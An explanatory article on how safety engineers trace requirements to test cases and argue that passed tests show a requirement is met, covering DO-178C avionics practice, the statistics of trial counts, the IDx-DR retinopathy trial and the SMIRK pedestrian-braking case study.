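# Tracing AI safety requirements to test cases as evidence that the requirements are met

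## Safety requirements, test cases and the argument between them

In requirements-to-test tracing, a safety engineering practice, developers record which tests check each safety requirement and the results of those tests. Makers of aircraft, trains, cars and spacecraft keep these records partly to see what they have not yet tested and what they must retest after a change. They then give the same records to a regulator or an independent assessor as evidence that the system meets its safety requirements.

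That second use depends on an inference from test results to the requirement. Engineers run a test on particular inputs, on one version of the system, in one setting, but the requirement usually applies every time anyone uses the system. Over several decades, engineers have learned to make this inference fairly well for software that programmers write line by line. Many newer products also contain a trained model, a component that learns its behaviour from data. Developers of driver assistance, diagnostic software and chatbots still write requirements and run tests, but parts of the older reasoning do not apply to trained models. That reasoning is easiest to follow in conventional software, where engineers first developed it.

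### One hazard, one requirement, one test

NASA's *SWE-052*, the entry on tracing in the agency's software engineering handbook, gives the example of a spacecraft with a folded solar array and software that controls the devices that unfold it. One hazard (a condition that can lead to harm) is that the array unfolds at the wrong moment, such as while the spacecraft is still on its rocket. NASA advises that the software should leave those devices switched off whenever the computer starts up. This is a safety requirement, meaning a statement of what a system must or must not do for a hazard to stay acceptably unlikely or harmless.

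Now suppose an engineer writes a test for it (the details from here on are invented). The engineer restarts the flight computer, watches the power line to each device for ten seconds, and fails the software if any line goes live. This is a test case, which is an input or scenario with stated conditions and a rule for deciding pass or fail. Version 2.3 of the software passes. The engineer writes a test report, a record of which tests the team ran, on which version, and with what results. The engineer also notes in the project database that test case TC-31 checks requirement SR-7, and that SR-7 exists because of hazard H-2. Each of those two notes is a trace link, a recorded connection between two items.

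The passed test is part of verification, which establishes that a system meets its requirements. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) sum up verification as the question "are we building the system right?" in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide to testing aircraft software. Validation establishes that the requirements are the right ones. A system can meet all its requirements even when they are the wrong ones. For example, a fault in mid-flight might also power up the unfolding devices, hours after a clean start. SR-7 would then cover only part of the hazard, and the engineer would not discover this by restarting the computer, however many times the test was repeated.

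Validation has several parts. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) ask for requirements that are well-defined, complete and valid. They treat these qualities separately because a set of requirements can have one and lack another. For example, SR-7 is clear and sensible, but a set containing only SR-7 is incomplete.

### The safety case

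A developer who wants approval has to combine many such results, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), take their definition from a British defence standard but leave out its adjectives "compelling, comprehensible and valid". They do so for the good reason that a bad safety case is still a safety case, and an assessor has to be able to identify it as one before finding it unconvincing.

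A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the unfolding devices stay off at start-up". Evidence is the factual material that supports the claims, such as the test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. A claim like "the spacecraft is acceptably safe" is too broad for any one piece of evidence to settle, so the developer breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test report or an analysis to address directly. Each step in this breakdown must be justified by a further statement, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. If a developer splits "the array cannot unfold early" into one claim about start-up and another about command handling, the side claim is that these two together cover every way in which the array could unfold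 early.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false, such as a log from a later restart that shows a device drawing current. Others only remove the support for the claim, such as the discovery that the meter was unplugged during the test. The devices may well have stayed off in that test, but the developer no longer has grounds for saying so.

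*Safety Evidence Traceability*, by Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, distinguishes an artefact (a document, a file of results) from a piece of evidence, which it defines as the use of that artefact to support a claim. The report on TC-31 supports a claim about start-up. A developer could also link it to a claim about mid-flight behaviour, and the database would accept the link without raising an error.

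### Tracing in airborne software

The best-documented example of tracing comes from aviation. In December 2011 the American standards body RTCA issued DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that updated DO-178B from 1992. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way, but not the only one, to show that software complies with the airworthiness rules. DO-178C is a reasonable stand-in for standards in other fields, because *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, found that software safety standards share principles that stay constant across domains.

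DO-178C sorts software by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, Level D is for software whose worst effect is minor, and Level E has no objectives. System engineers first analyse the hazards, a step outside the standard, and hand some of the resulting requirements to the software team, which refines them into high-level requirements. From Level C upwards, the team also writes low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from. Programmers turn those into source code, and a compiler turns the source code into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. Testers then check the executable code against the high-level requirements and, from Level C upwards, against the low-level ones too. The team records trace links at each step, and Nair and colleagues call the result a chain of evidence.

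Some requirements don't trace to any higher-level requirement. For example, a team may need a rule for how two programs share memory that nobody considered at the higher level. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the team must pass them to the safety engineers, because a choice that looks like a design detail can create a hazard.

Engineers often keep trace links in a traceability matrix, a table with requirements on one side and test cases or other items on the other. The following invented matrix for the solar array has two gaps.

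| Hazard | Requirement | Code | Test case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-2: array unfolds early | SR-7: devices off at start-up | start-up routine | TC-31 | Pass, version 2.3 |
| H-2: array unfolds early | SR-8: safety lock stays on until commands arrive in the right order | command checker | (none) | (none) |
| (none) | (none) | workshop routine that unfolds the array | (none) | (none) |

Reading forwards, from hazard to test, reveals the untested requirement in the second row. Reading backwards reveals the routine in the third row, which no requirement covers. A programmer added it so that technicians could unfold the array in the workshop, and it is still in the flight software. Testers working from the requirements would not think to try it, yet it can cause the hazard that the other two rows are meant to prevent. NASA calls such items orphans. The team has to decide whether each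 one is necessary and, if it is, write the missing requirement. Reading backwards also reveals tests that check no requirement.

People forget to record things, so a matrix can look complete when the software is not. Aircraft developers therefore add a mechanical check called structural coverage analysis. They run all the tests they wrote from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. If some code was not exercised, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that writing a test by reading the leftover code proves little, because a tester who works from the code tends to take whatever it does as the expected answer. Such a test can never reveal that the programmers forgot to implement a requirement.

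How thoroughly the tests must cover the code depends on the level. At Level C the tests must run every statement at least once. This is a weak requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues give a fragment with two "if" statements in which a single test runs every line but would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first. At Level B the tests must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage: the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome independently. For the decision "A or B" that takes three tests, one with only A true, one with only B true and one with neither true.

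All of this assumes that somebody can read the code and assign it to a requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that in a neural network, a requirement may be traceable only to the entire network or a broad set of training data.

### From a passed test to a met requirement

DO-178C contains very little explanation of why the evidence it requires is enough. When Holloway and Graydon wrote out the safety case that the standard implies, they found little reasoning connecting the evidence to the claims. They had to insert a stock statement that meeting the listed objectives is sufficient. The committee that wrote the standard had attempted a full rationale. Its members largely agreed on which objectives were necessary but agreed much less on why.

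So the inference from "the test passed" to "the system meets the requirement" has to be reconstructed. It needs five premises.

1. The requirement captures the hazard. This fails when the engineers overlook a way in which the hazard can arise, so that a system can do everything the requirement asks and still cause harm.
2. The test case checks the property that the requirement names. This fails when the test measures a neighbouring property, for instance whether the software sent an "off" command when the requirement was that the power be off.
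3. The result can be trusted. This fails when the instrument, the rule for passing or the record of the test is wrong.
4. The cases tested stand for all the cases the requirement covers. This fails when the system behaves differently on some input that nobody tried.
5. The system in use is the system tested, in the conditions tested. This fails when someone changes the system after the test, or uses it somewhere that the test did not represent.

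Therefore the system meets the requirement.

Premises 2 to 5 are enough to conclude that the system meets the requirement as written. Without premise 1, that conclusion doesn't show that the hazard is addressed. A trace link by itself establishes none of the five premises. It records that somebody connected a test to a requirement, and an assessor still has to check whether the test is appropriate for that requirement.

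In aviation, each premise has some organised support, but the support is uneven. DO-178C leaves premise 1 almost entirely to the separate safety process. Holloway and Graydon stress that correct software is not necessarily safe, and that the standard can treat the two as equivalent only because safety engineers in that process are supposed to have supplied every requirement that safety needs. If they left one out, or asked for something dangerous, a team that follows DO-178C faithfully will produce software that meets its requirements but is unsafe.

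For premise 2, the developers must show that every requirement has test cases with both normal and abnormal inputs. From Level C upwards, they must also show that each high-level requirement is verifiable. Some safety requirements are untestable, meaning that no feasible set of test cases can establish that the system satisfies them. For these, developers fall back on indirect verification, which relies on something other than a test of the requirement itself, such as proof, analysis, tests of smaller requirements or a separate monitor.

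Premise 3 depends partly on who did the work. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author of an item must carry out many of the checks on it. Nair and colleagues want the records to include who created each artefact, when, and who approved it, and they note that evidence about a reviewer's competence can lower confidence in the review. Such evidence must itself be trusted, which leads to a regress. Under the standard, every record should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable, but Holloway and Graydon also found that no objective directly requires a developer to show, for example, that the software requirements are complete.

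Testing every combination of inputs is not a practical way to support premise 4 when a decision has many inputs. An exercise in Hayhurst and colleagues' paper uses a decision with 36 inputs, each either true or false. Trying every combination would take 2<sup>36</sup> test cases, about 69 billion, which would run for nearly 22 years at 100 a second. The Level A software of five real avionics units contained two logical expressions with at least that many conditions. Modified condition/decision coverage can reduce the number of test cases to 37, one more than the number of inputs. Passing those 37 tests does not prove that the remaining billions of combinations are handled correctly, but it gives decent grounds for confidence because an engineer can read the decision in the source code and see how each condition is used in it.

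A smaller example in the same tutorial shows why the choice of test cases matters. Software must report when a stop light is red. One programmer writes "red is on if the red lamp is lit", and another writes "red is on if neither green nor yellow is lit". The tutorial treats the two as equivalent, which is true as long as exactly one lamp is lit, and a tester who tries red, yellow and green in turn will pass both. If all three lamps are dead, the first program reports no red light and the second reports one. Whether the tester should have tried that case depends on what the requirement covers, and the person who wrote the requirement may never have considered a dead lamp.

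Premise 5 gets the most routine attention. Developers must show that the executable code is compatible with the computer that will run it in flight, so they test it on that computer. They label every version of every item and control the tools too, because a different compiler version can produce slightly different code from the same source. Further controls ensure that only authorised versions get onto an aircraft. When a developer modifies approved software, the FAA asks for a change impact analysis, which identifies what the modification affects and which verification the developer must repeat. Trace links make that analysis practical because they lead from the changed item to the tests that depended on it.

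It is harder to keep a system "in the conditions tested" than to keep its version number fixed. Developers of automated vehicles write down an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which they intend the system to work. Premise 5 then requires that the tests represent that domain and that the vehicle stays inside it. The version can also change outside the developer's control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes applications that depend on another company's language model, which that company may update without telling the people who tested it.

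## When a test result directly shows that a requirement is met

For some requirements, an assessor can see at a glance that a test result shows the requirement is met. The restart test on the solar array, TC-31, comes close. If the engineer restarts the flight computer and the meter shows no current on any line, the result is direct evidence, because no further argument is needed to show that the devices stayed off at that restart.

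Requirements on trained models are rarely so simple, because they usually limit how often the model may be wrong. A test can still show directly that a model meets such a requirement, but only if the developers wrote the requirement in a suitable form and ran enough trials.

### The claim and the report

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include a pattern for attaching a test report to a claim. The developer has to show that the report demonstrates the claim and that the report is trustworthy.

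For the first part, they set a strict rule that the claim attached to the evidence should be an agreed fact and that the developer should spell out any further inference elsewhere in the safety case. For TC-31, the agreed fact is that version 2.3 left every device off for ten seconds after one restart. The claim that the devices stay off at every start-up goes further, so the developer has to argue for it, perhaps by pointing out that the start-up routine runs the same instructions each time. Writing the inference down lets an assessor dispute it, whereas attaching the report directly to the broader claim would hide it in the trace link.

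Trustworthiness covers whether the report is consistent, traceable and reliable. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest supporting it with a good process, competent people, version control tools and adequate security. If one process produced many reports, the developer can argue once, in a separate claim, that the process is trustworthy. This saves work, but a problem with the process then undermines every claim that relied on it.

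### Writing a requirement that a test can settle

No test result can settle whether a car meets the requirement "The car shall reliably recognise stop signs", because the requirement doesn't specify how reliable the car must be. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that when a system contains a trained model, it may be impossible to demonstrate with a 100% guarantee that it meets even a clear and precise requirement. They recommend defining a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible. This takes expertise in both risk management and machine learning, because someone has to translate statistical confidence into acceptable risk.

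Existing safety standards define no target failure probabilities for software. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, explain why such targets are reasonable for trained models. Some faults very likely remain in the model, and engineers have good techniques for estimating how often inputs will trigger them. Although software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, its failures are still a matter of chance because nobody knows in advance which images the car's camera will record.

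Their worked example is a component that decides whether an image contains a stop sign. It includes everything that a test needs to settle the requirement:

- **Quantity:** the share of stop-sign images in which the component reports no sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong.
- **Threshold:** 0.2%.
- **Population:** images of stop signs on public streets in Germany.
- **Confidence level:** 99.99%, so a component that exceeds the threshold has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing.
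- **Pass rule:** fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images.

The engineers have to fix all of these before they see any results. Otherwise they could find 180 misses and then decide that a threshold of 0.25% is acceptable. The pass rule allows at most 149 misses in 100,000, or about 0.15%, which is stricter than the threshold. This margin allows for luck, because a component that really misses 0.2% of signs will sometimes do better than that on a particular set of images.

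### How many trials are enough

The calculation is simplest when the system passes every trial. Suppose the system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Now let *p* be the highest failure rate that the requirement allows, and let *C* be the confidence level. The engineers want a system at that limit to have a chance of no more than 1 − *C* of passing every trial:

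(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives the number of failure-free trials they need:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up to a whole number.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 7% takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.93) = 41.3, so 42 independent trials without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. At this confidence level, the number of trials is close to 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. For some hazards, the acceptable rate is too low for any feasible test to confirm.

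The 95% describes the test procedure. A system at the limit would pass less than one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% probability that the tested system is below the limit, which would also depend on what the engineers had reason to believe before testing.

If some trials fail, the system can still meet the requirement, but the engineers need more trials to show it. At 95% confidence the numbers are:

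| Highest failure rate allowed | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 66 | 88 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

They also have to choose the column before they start. Suppose they plan 42 trials for the 7% limit, see one failure, and then run 24 more so that they can use the one-failure column. A system that fails exactly 7% of the time now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to just over 7%.

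Allowing for failures only makes sense when the requirement sets an acceptable failure rate. If the requirement is that the devices never switch on at start-up, one failure shows that it isn't met. If the developers retrain the model after a failure, the earlier passes no longer count towards the new version's total.

A test that allows no failures needs less data than one that allows some, but a system that meets the requirement can easily fail it. For the stop-sign requirement, 4,601 images without a miss would be enough. However, a component that misses 0.1% of signs, half the permitted rate, would have only a 1% chance of passing that test. In the test with 100,000 images, the same component would miss about 100 and almost certainly pass.

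### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A car that films one stop sign for three seconds at 30 frames a second records 90 images, but these are closer to one trial than to 90, because a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next.

The trials must also represent the population in the requirement. Ten thousand photographs taken in summer give little evidence about signs covered in snow, however high the resulting confidence level. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) lists representativeness as one of three properties of dependable test data. The other two are that the developers did not use the data while building the model, and that the labels are correct. Correct labels matter more as the threshold gets lower. In the stop-sign test, 150 wrongly labelled images would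 be only 0.15% of the total, but they would outnumber the misses that the pass rule allows.

Even a perfect sample represents only the conditions the engineers planned for. In the stop-sign example, a car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that the component always fails outside its intended conditions. If 0.05% of inputs fall outside those conditions, they use up a quarter of the 0.2% allowance, and the test has to show a failure rate of about 0.15% for the rest. By the same calculation as before, the number of misses allowed in 100,000 images falls to about 105. The 0.05% itself comes largely from expert judgement, so the final claim is no longer based on testing alone.

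### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor's review, whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine to be authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA based its decision partly on a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

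The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in the United States between January and July 2017. All were at least 22 years old and had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for IDx-DR. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these wider photographs by majority vote, and their grades served as the correct answers.

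The investigators had 819 complete results. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system reports as negative.

| | Correct results | Estimate | 95% interval | Rate to rule out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

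The estimates differ slightly from the raw proportions because they come from a statistical model that the investigators had specified in advance.

The last two columns are easy to confuse. According to their methods, Abràmoff and colleagues tested the estimates statistically against 75% and 77.5%. They also report that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% and 82.5%, and both estimates are higher than those figures. These higher figures were the performance they assumed when planning the trial, and also reflected regulatory requirements.

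This matters for sensitivity but not for specificity, whose whole interval lies above 82.5%. The sensitivity interval begins at 81.8%, so the trial showed convincingly that sensitivity is above 75% but did not show with the same confidence that it is above 85%. To show that, IDx-DR would have had to detect about 179 of the 198 patients with the disease, six more than it did. If a developer recorded "sensitivity requirement: pass" in a traceability matrix, a reader could not tell which of these requirements the system had passed.

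The lower bar is still meaningful. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. A system that reliably detects more than 75% would be useful in a clinic where many patients get no eye examination.

IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, which gives an assessor reason to doubt the results. To reduce that doubt, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial, held the results and images, and kept IDx from accessing them until the data were final. A separate research organisation managed and audited the data. Neither the expert readers nor the statisticians could see the system's outputs.

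Missing results are another possible source of error. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete grade from the experts. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results assuming the system had been wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The interval still excludes 75%, but even the estimate is now below 85%.

IDx-DR reported that the photographs of another 33 people were too poor to use, and the main analysis left these people out. Ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed cases would lower sensitivity to about 83%, but that seems too harsh if the clinic sends such patients to a specialist anyway. The stop-sign requirement has a similar exemption for images on which the component gives a warning. In both cases the developers should state the exemption in the requirement, because it depends on somebody acting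 on the warning.

The sample was not entirely typical of the population either. Partway through the trial, the investigators began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, as their protocol allowed, to find enough cases. Of the 198 people with the disease, 101 were recruited this way. If their disease was more advanced and easier to see, the trial would overstate sensitivity in ordinary patients. The investigators corrected specificity, but not sensitivity, for this recruitment. But they found that blood sugar control had no significant effect on sensitivity, which is somewhat reassuring.

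Sensitivity also depends on how experts determine the correct answer. An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset, where the experts graded the same images as the software. In the trial, the experts had better photographs covering more than twice the area, so they could find disease that was not visible in the software's images. The April 2026 review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study of IDx-DR in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard. A requirement of "85% sensitivity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grading standard.

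### Later versions and other devices

The trial result applies to the version the contractor locked. When the manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, sought clearance for version 2.3 in 2022, it ran the new version on data from the original trial. Innolitics' *K213037 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc.*, an entry in a database of FDA decisions, gives a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, with intervals similar to the earlier ones. Using the same patients makes the two versions easy to compare, although a test set becomes less informative as developers reuse it.

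Another eye-screening system, AEYE-DS, received FDA clearance in November 2022. According to Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc.*, its targets were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, and it achieved 93.0% and 91.4% in a study of 531 people. IDx-DR, which screens for the same disease, had a higher sensitivity target (85%) and a lower specificity target (82.5%). Neither trial could show which pair of targets was right. That is a question of validation, and the answer depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient with the disease than to refer a healthy one.

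### What regulators ask for

The FDA's current guidance on evidence for such devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is a non-binding draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the performance criteria they set in advance and to give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. It also recommends separate results for important subgroups, such as those defined by patient age, clinical site or imaging equipment. An overall sensitivity of 87% could hide a much lower figure for one type of camera.

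The agency also wants to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from completely different clinics, and whether the manufacturer kept the test data from the people who built the model. In one of the agency's examples, a model can learn to associate rulers with skin cancer because doctors sometimes place a ruler beside a suspected cancer before photographing it. If the test photographs contain rulers in the same pattern, the model will get the right answers by relying on the rulers, and a large sample will only make the result look more certain.

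In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance for devices that will change after approval, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens describes such a plan as a document that sets out which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. The manufacturer can thus agree on the tests for a new version before building it. Guidance for devices based on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked, among other things, how to evaluate these devices before they reach the market.

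Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act puts a similar idea into law. Before high-risk AI systems reach the market, their providers must test them against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose. The article gives no numbers, so providers must choose and defend their own.

These obligations do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

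## Following a pedestrian-braking system's requirements to their tests

The IDx-DR trial had two main targets, but most safety-critical systems have many more requirements, and an assessor has to follow each one through several documents to reach a test result. Companies rarely publish those documents. SMIRK is an exception. It is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that the Swedish research institute RISE and several companies developed to run in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its requirements, data, test results and safety case. They stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

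SMIRK is now a few years old, and later work has built on it. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes an extension with 104 sequences in which several pedestrians cross the road, whereas the original never shows more than one. SMIRK's safety case uses a method called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Two new versions of AMLAS appeared in 2025, one of them for a different kind of learning.

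### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS takes a list of system safety requirements and leads to a safety case for the trained model. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Safety engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the model has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into requirements on the model's performance (how often it is right) and its robustness (whether it stays right when the inputs vary).
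3. **Data.** Developers write requirements for the data, then produce separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on the verification data.
6. **Deployment.** The developers install the model in the full system and test the two together.

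Each stage produces part of the safety case, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. For SMIRK, the process produced a total of 34 documents, data sets and sets of results.

The revised version, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), keeps the six stages but puts more emphasis on deployment. Developers now record their assumptions about the hardware, software libraries and inputs, and monitor whether those assumptions still hold once the system is in use.

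The other 2025 version covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Such a model has no fixed data set to link a requirement to, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. One requirement in its example is that a delivery vehicle must not hit an obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably allows a collision on at most one mission in ten, but a tester would have to confirm this before writing a pass rule.

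### From one requirement to twelve

SMIRK uses a radar to track objects ahead and calculate when the car would hit them. If a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a trained model, the detector, which reports whether it contains a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks any detection. The main part of the cage is a second trained model that rejects images unlike those in its training data. If the detection passes the cage's checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

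The operational design domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

SMIRK has one top-level safety requirement: it must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could kill the pedestrian, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake when no pedestrian is there, which could be fatal too, and the driver could not intervene. They therefore split the requirement in two. The model must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

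This split needs a side claim that the two halves together cover the original requirement, and they don't quite. False braking for a shop mannequin would violate the top-level requirement, but the second half doesn't cover this case because a mannequin looks very much like the training data.

The developers then wrote six performance requirements and four robustness requirements, mostly by adapting earlier work on pedestrian detection at crossings. They added two of the robustness requirements, on size and appearance, only after reviewers noticed during a formal inspection that they were missing.

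Four of the performance requirements apply within 80 metres and one within 50. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, just under the 80-metre limit. But if a pedestrian runs towards the car at 15 km/h, the top pedestrian speed in the domain, the two are four seconds apart at 94 metres. For the first 14 of those metres, no performance requirement limits how often the model may miss the runner. This gap is probably harmless, since about 3.4 seconds remain once the runner is within 80 metres, but it is easy to overlook in a list of requirements.

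The first performance requirement is that the model identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. This number comes from the 2021 AMLAS guidance, where "an accuracy of at least 0.93" appears in an example included only for clarification. Borg and colleagues say that they reused the number and validated it in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Those tests could show that SMIRK reaches 93%, but not that 93% is enough to protect pedestrians.

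Paterson and colleagues outline how a developer could derive such a number. Their example starts from the number of stop signs a self-driving car may miss per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames it gets of each one and how much distance it needs to stop. The result is a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Their figures are illustrative too, but an assessor could challenge each step. SMIRK's 93% has no such derivation, so the first premise of the inference, that the requirement captures the hazard, has little support.

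### From requirements to data

SMIRK's developers wrote 20 data requirements in four groups: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. They then drew up a traceability matrix of the twelve model requirements against 19 of the data requirements. The matrix omits the requirement that the data contain both positive and negative examples. This omission may matter little, because the developers say they included that requirement mainly to align with earlier work and to anticipate assessors' questions. Two of the model requirements, on sequences of images and on speed, have no marks in the matrix because the developers considered them unrelated to the data.

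The developers produced the data by scripting 4,928 pedestrian scenarios in the simulator, with eight human figures each following the same 616 routes. The figure crosses the road on 560 of these routes, from either side, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. It walks along the road on the other 56, towards the car or away from it. Another 100 scenarios show plain geometric shapes crossing the road, as examples of objects that should not trigger braking. The car is stationary in every scenario.

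| Data set | Figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | cylinder |
| Internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | sphere, cone |
| Verification | woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | cube, pyramid |

The simulator's catalogue had only one child, a boy, and he appears only in the verification data. This makes the verification test more demanding, because the detector has to recognise a smaller figure than any it was trained on. But it also means that good internal test results gave the team no information about children. If the verification results for the boy had been bad, the obvious remedy would have been to train on him, which would have left no child to test with.

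An assessor can check some of the data requirements against the scenario list. One requires images of pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The speeds in the scripts are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no figure stands still and the image data do not meet the requirement as written. Borg and colleagues argue that the data do meet it because the outlines of the figures vary in shape, which indicates different arm and leg movements. The developers describe a stationary pedestrian as a difficult case for some detection systems. Three of the later system tests include one, and SMIRK braked each time.

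### The tests and their results

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that took no part in developing the model, led the verification. They tested the model on 208,884 images, 97% of which show a pedestrian. The model draws a box around each pedestrian it detects, and a detection counts as correct if the overlap between this box and the true one is at least half the total area the two cover.

The table gives the verification results. For the robustness requirements, which set no numerical limit, it gives the share of pedestrian images, across all distances, in which the model found the pedestrian.

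| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance 1: identifies pedestrians within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Performance 2: misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Performance 3: false positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Performance 4: runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
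| Performance 5: position error within 80 m | at most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst | no worse |
| Performance 6: speed in the simulator | at least 10 images a second | (none) | about 19 at the slowest |
| Robustness 1: all situations in the domain | none | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Robustness 2: any upright pose | none | running 98.7%, walking 97.6% | running 96.7%, walking 96.5% |
| Robustness 3: any size | none | child 93.9% | child 93.6% |
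| Robustness 4: any appearance | none | woman 99.9%, worker 99.9% | woman 99.9%, worker 96.2% |

The verification team concluded that SMIRK with its safety cage meets all the requirements. But under the fourth performance requirement, 99% of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss, so only 1% may have more. The results were judged against a limit of 3% instead, and 2.3% of SMIRK's sequences had more than one miss, which exceeds the required 1%. Without the cage, SMIRK easily meets the fourth requirement but fails the third. So on the verification data, neither version meets all six performance requirements as written.

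The developers also tested the complete system. They listed the ways a pedestrian scenario could vary, such as the figure, its direction and the speed of the car, which gave 2,430 combinations. They reduced these to 25 scenarios, intending every pair of values to occur together at least once. But 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair, because six figures and five directions already make 30. Only one of these scenarios has anyone walking or running straight towards the car. Another 13 scenarios used geometric shapes, and the team repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

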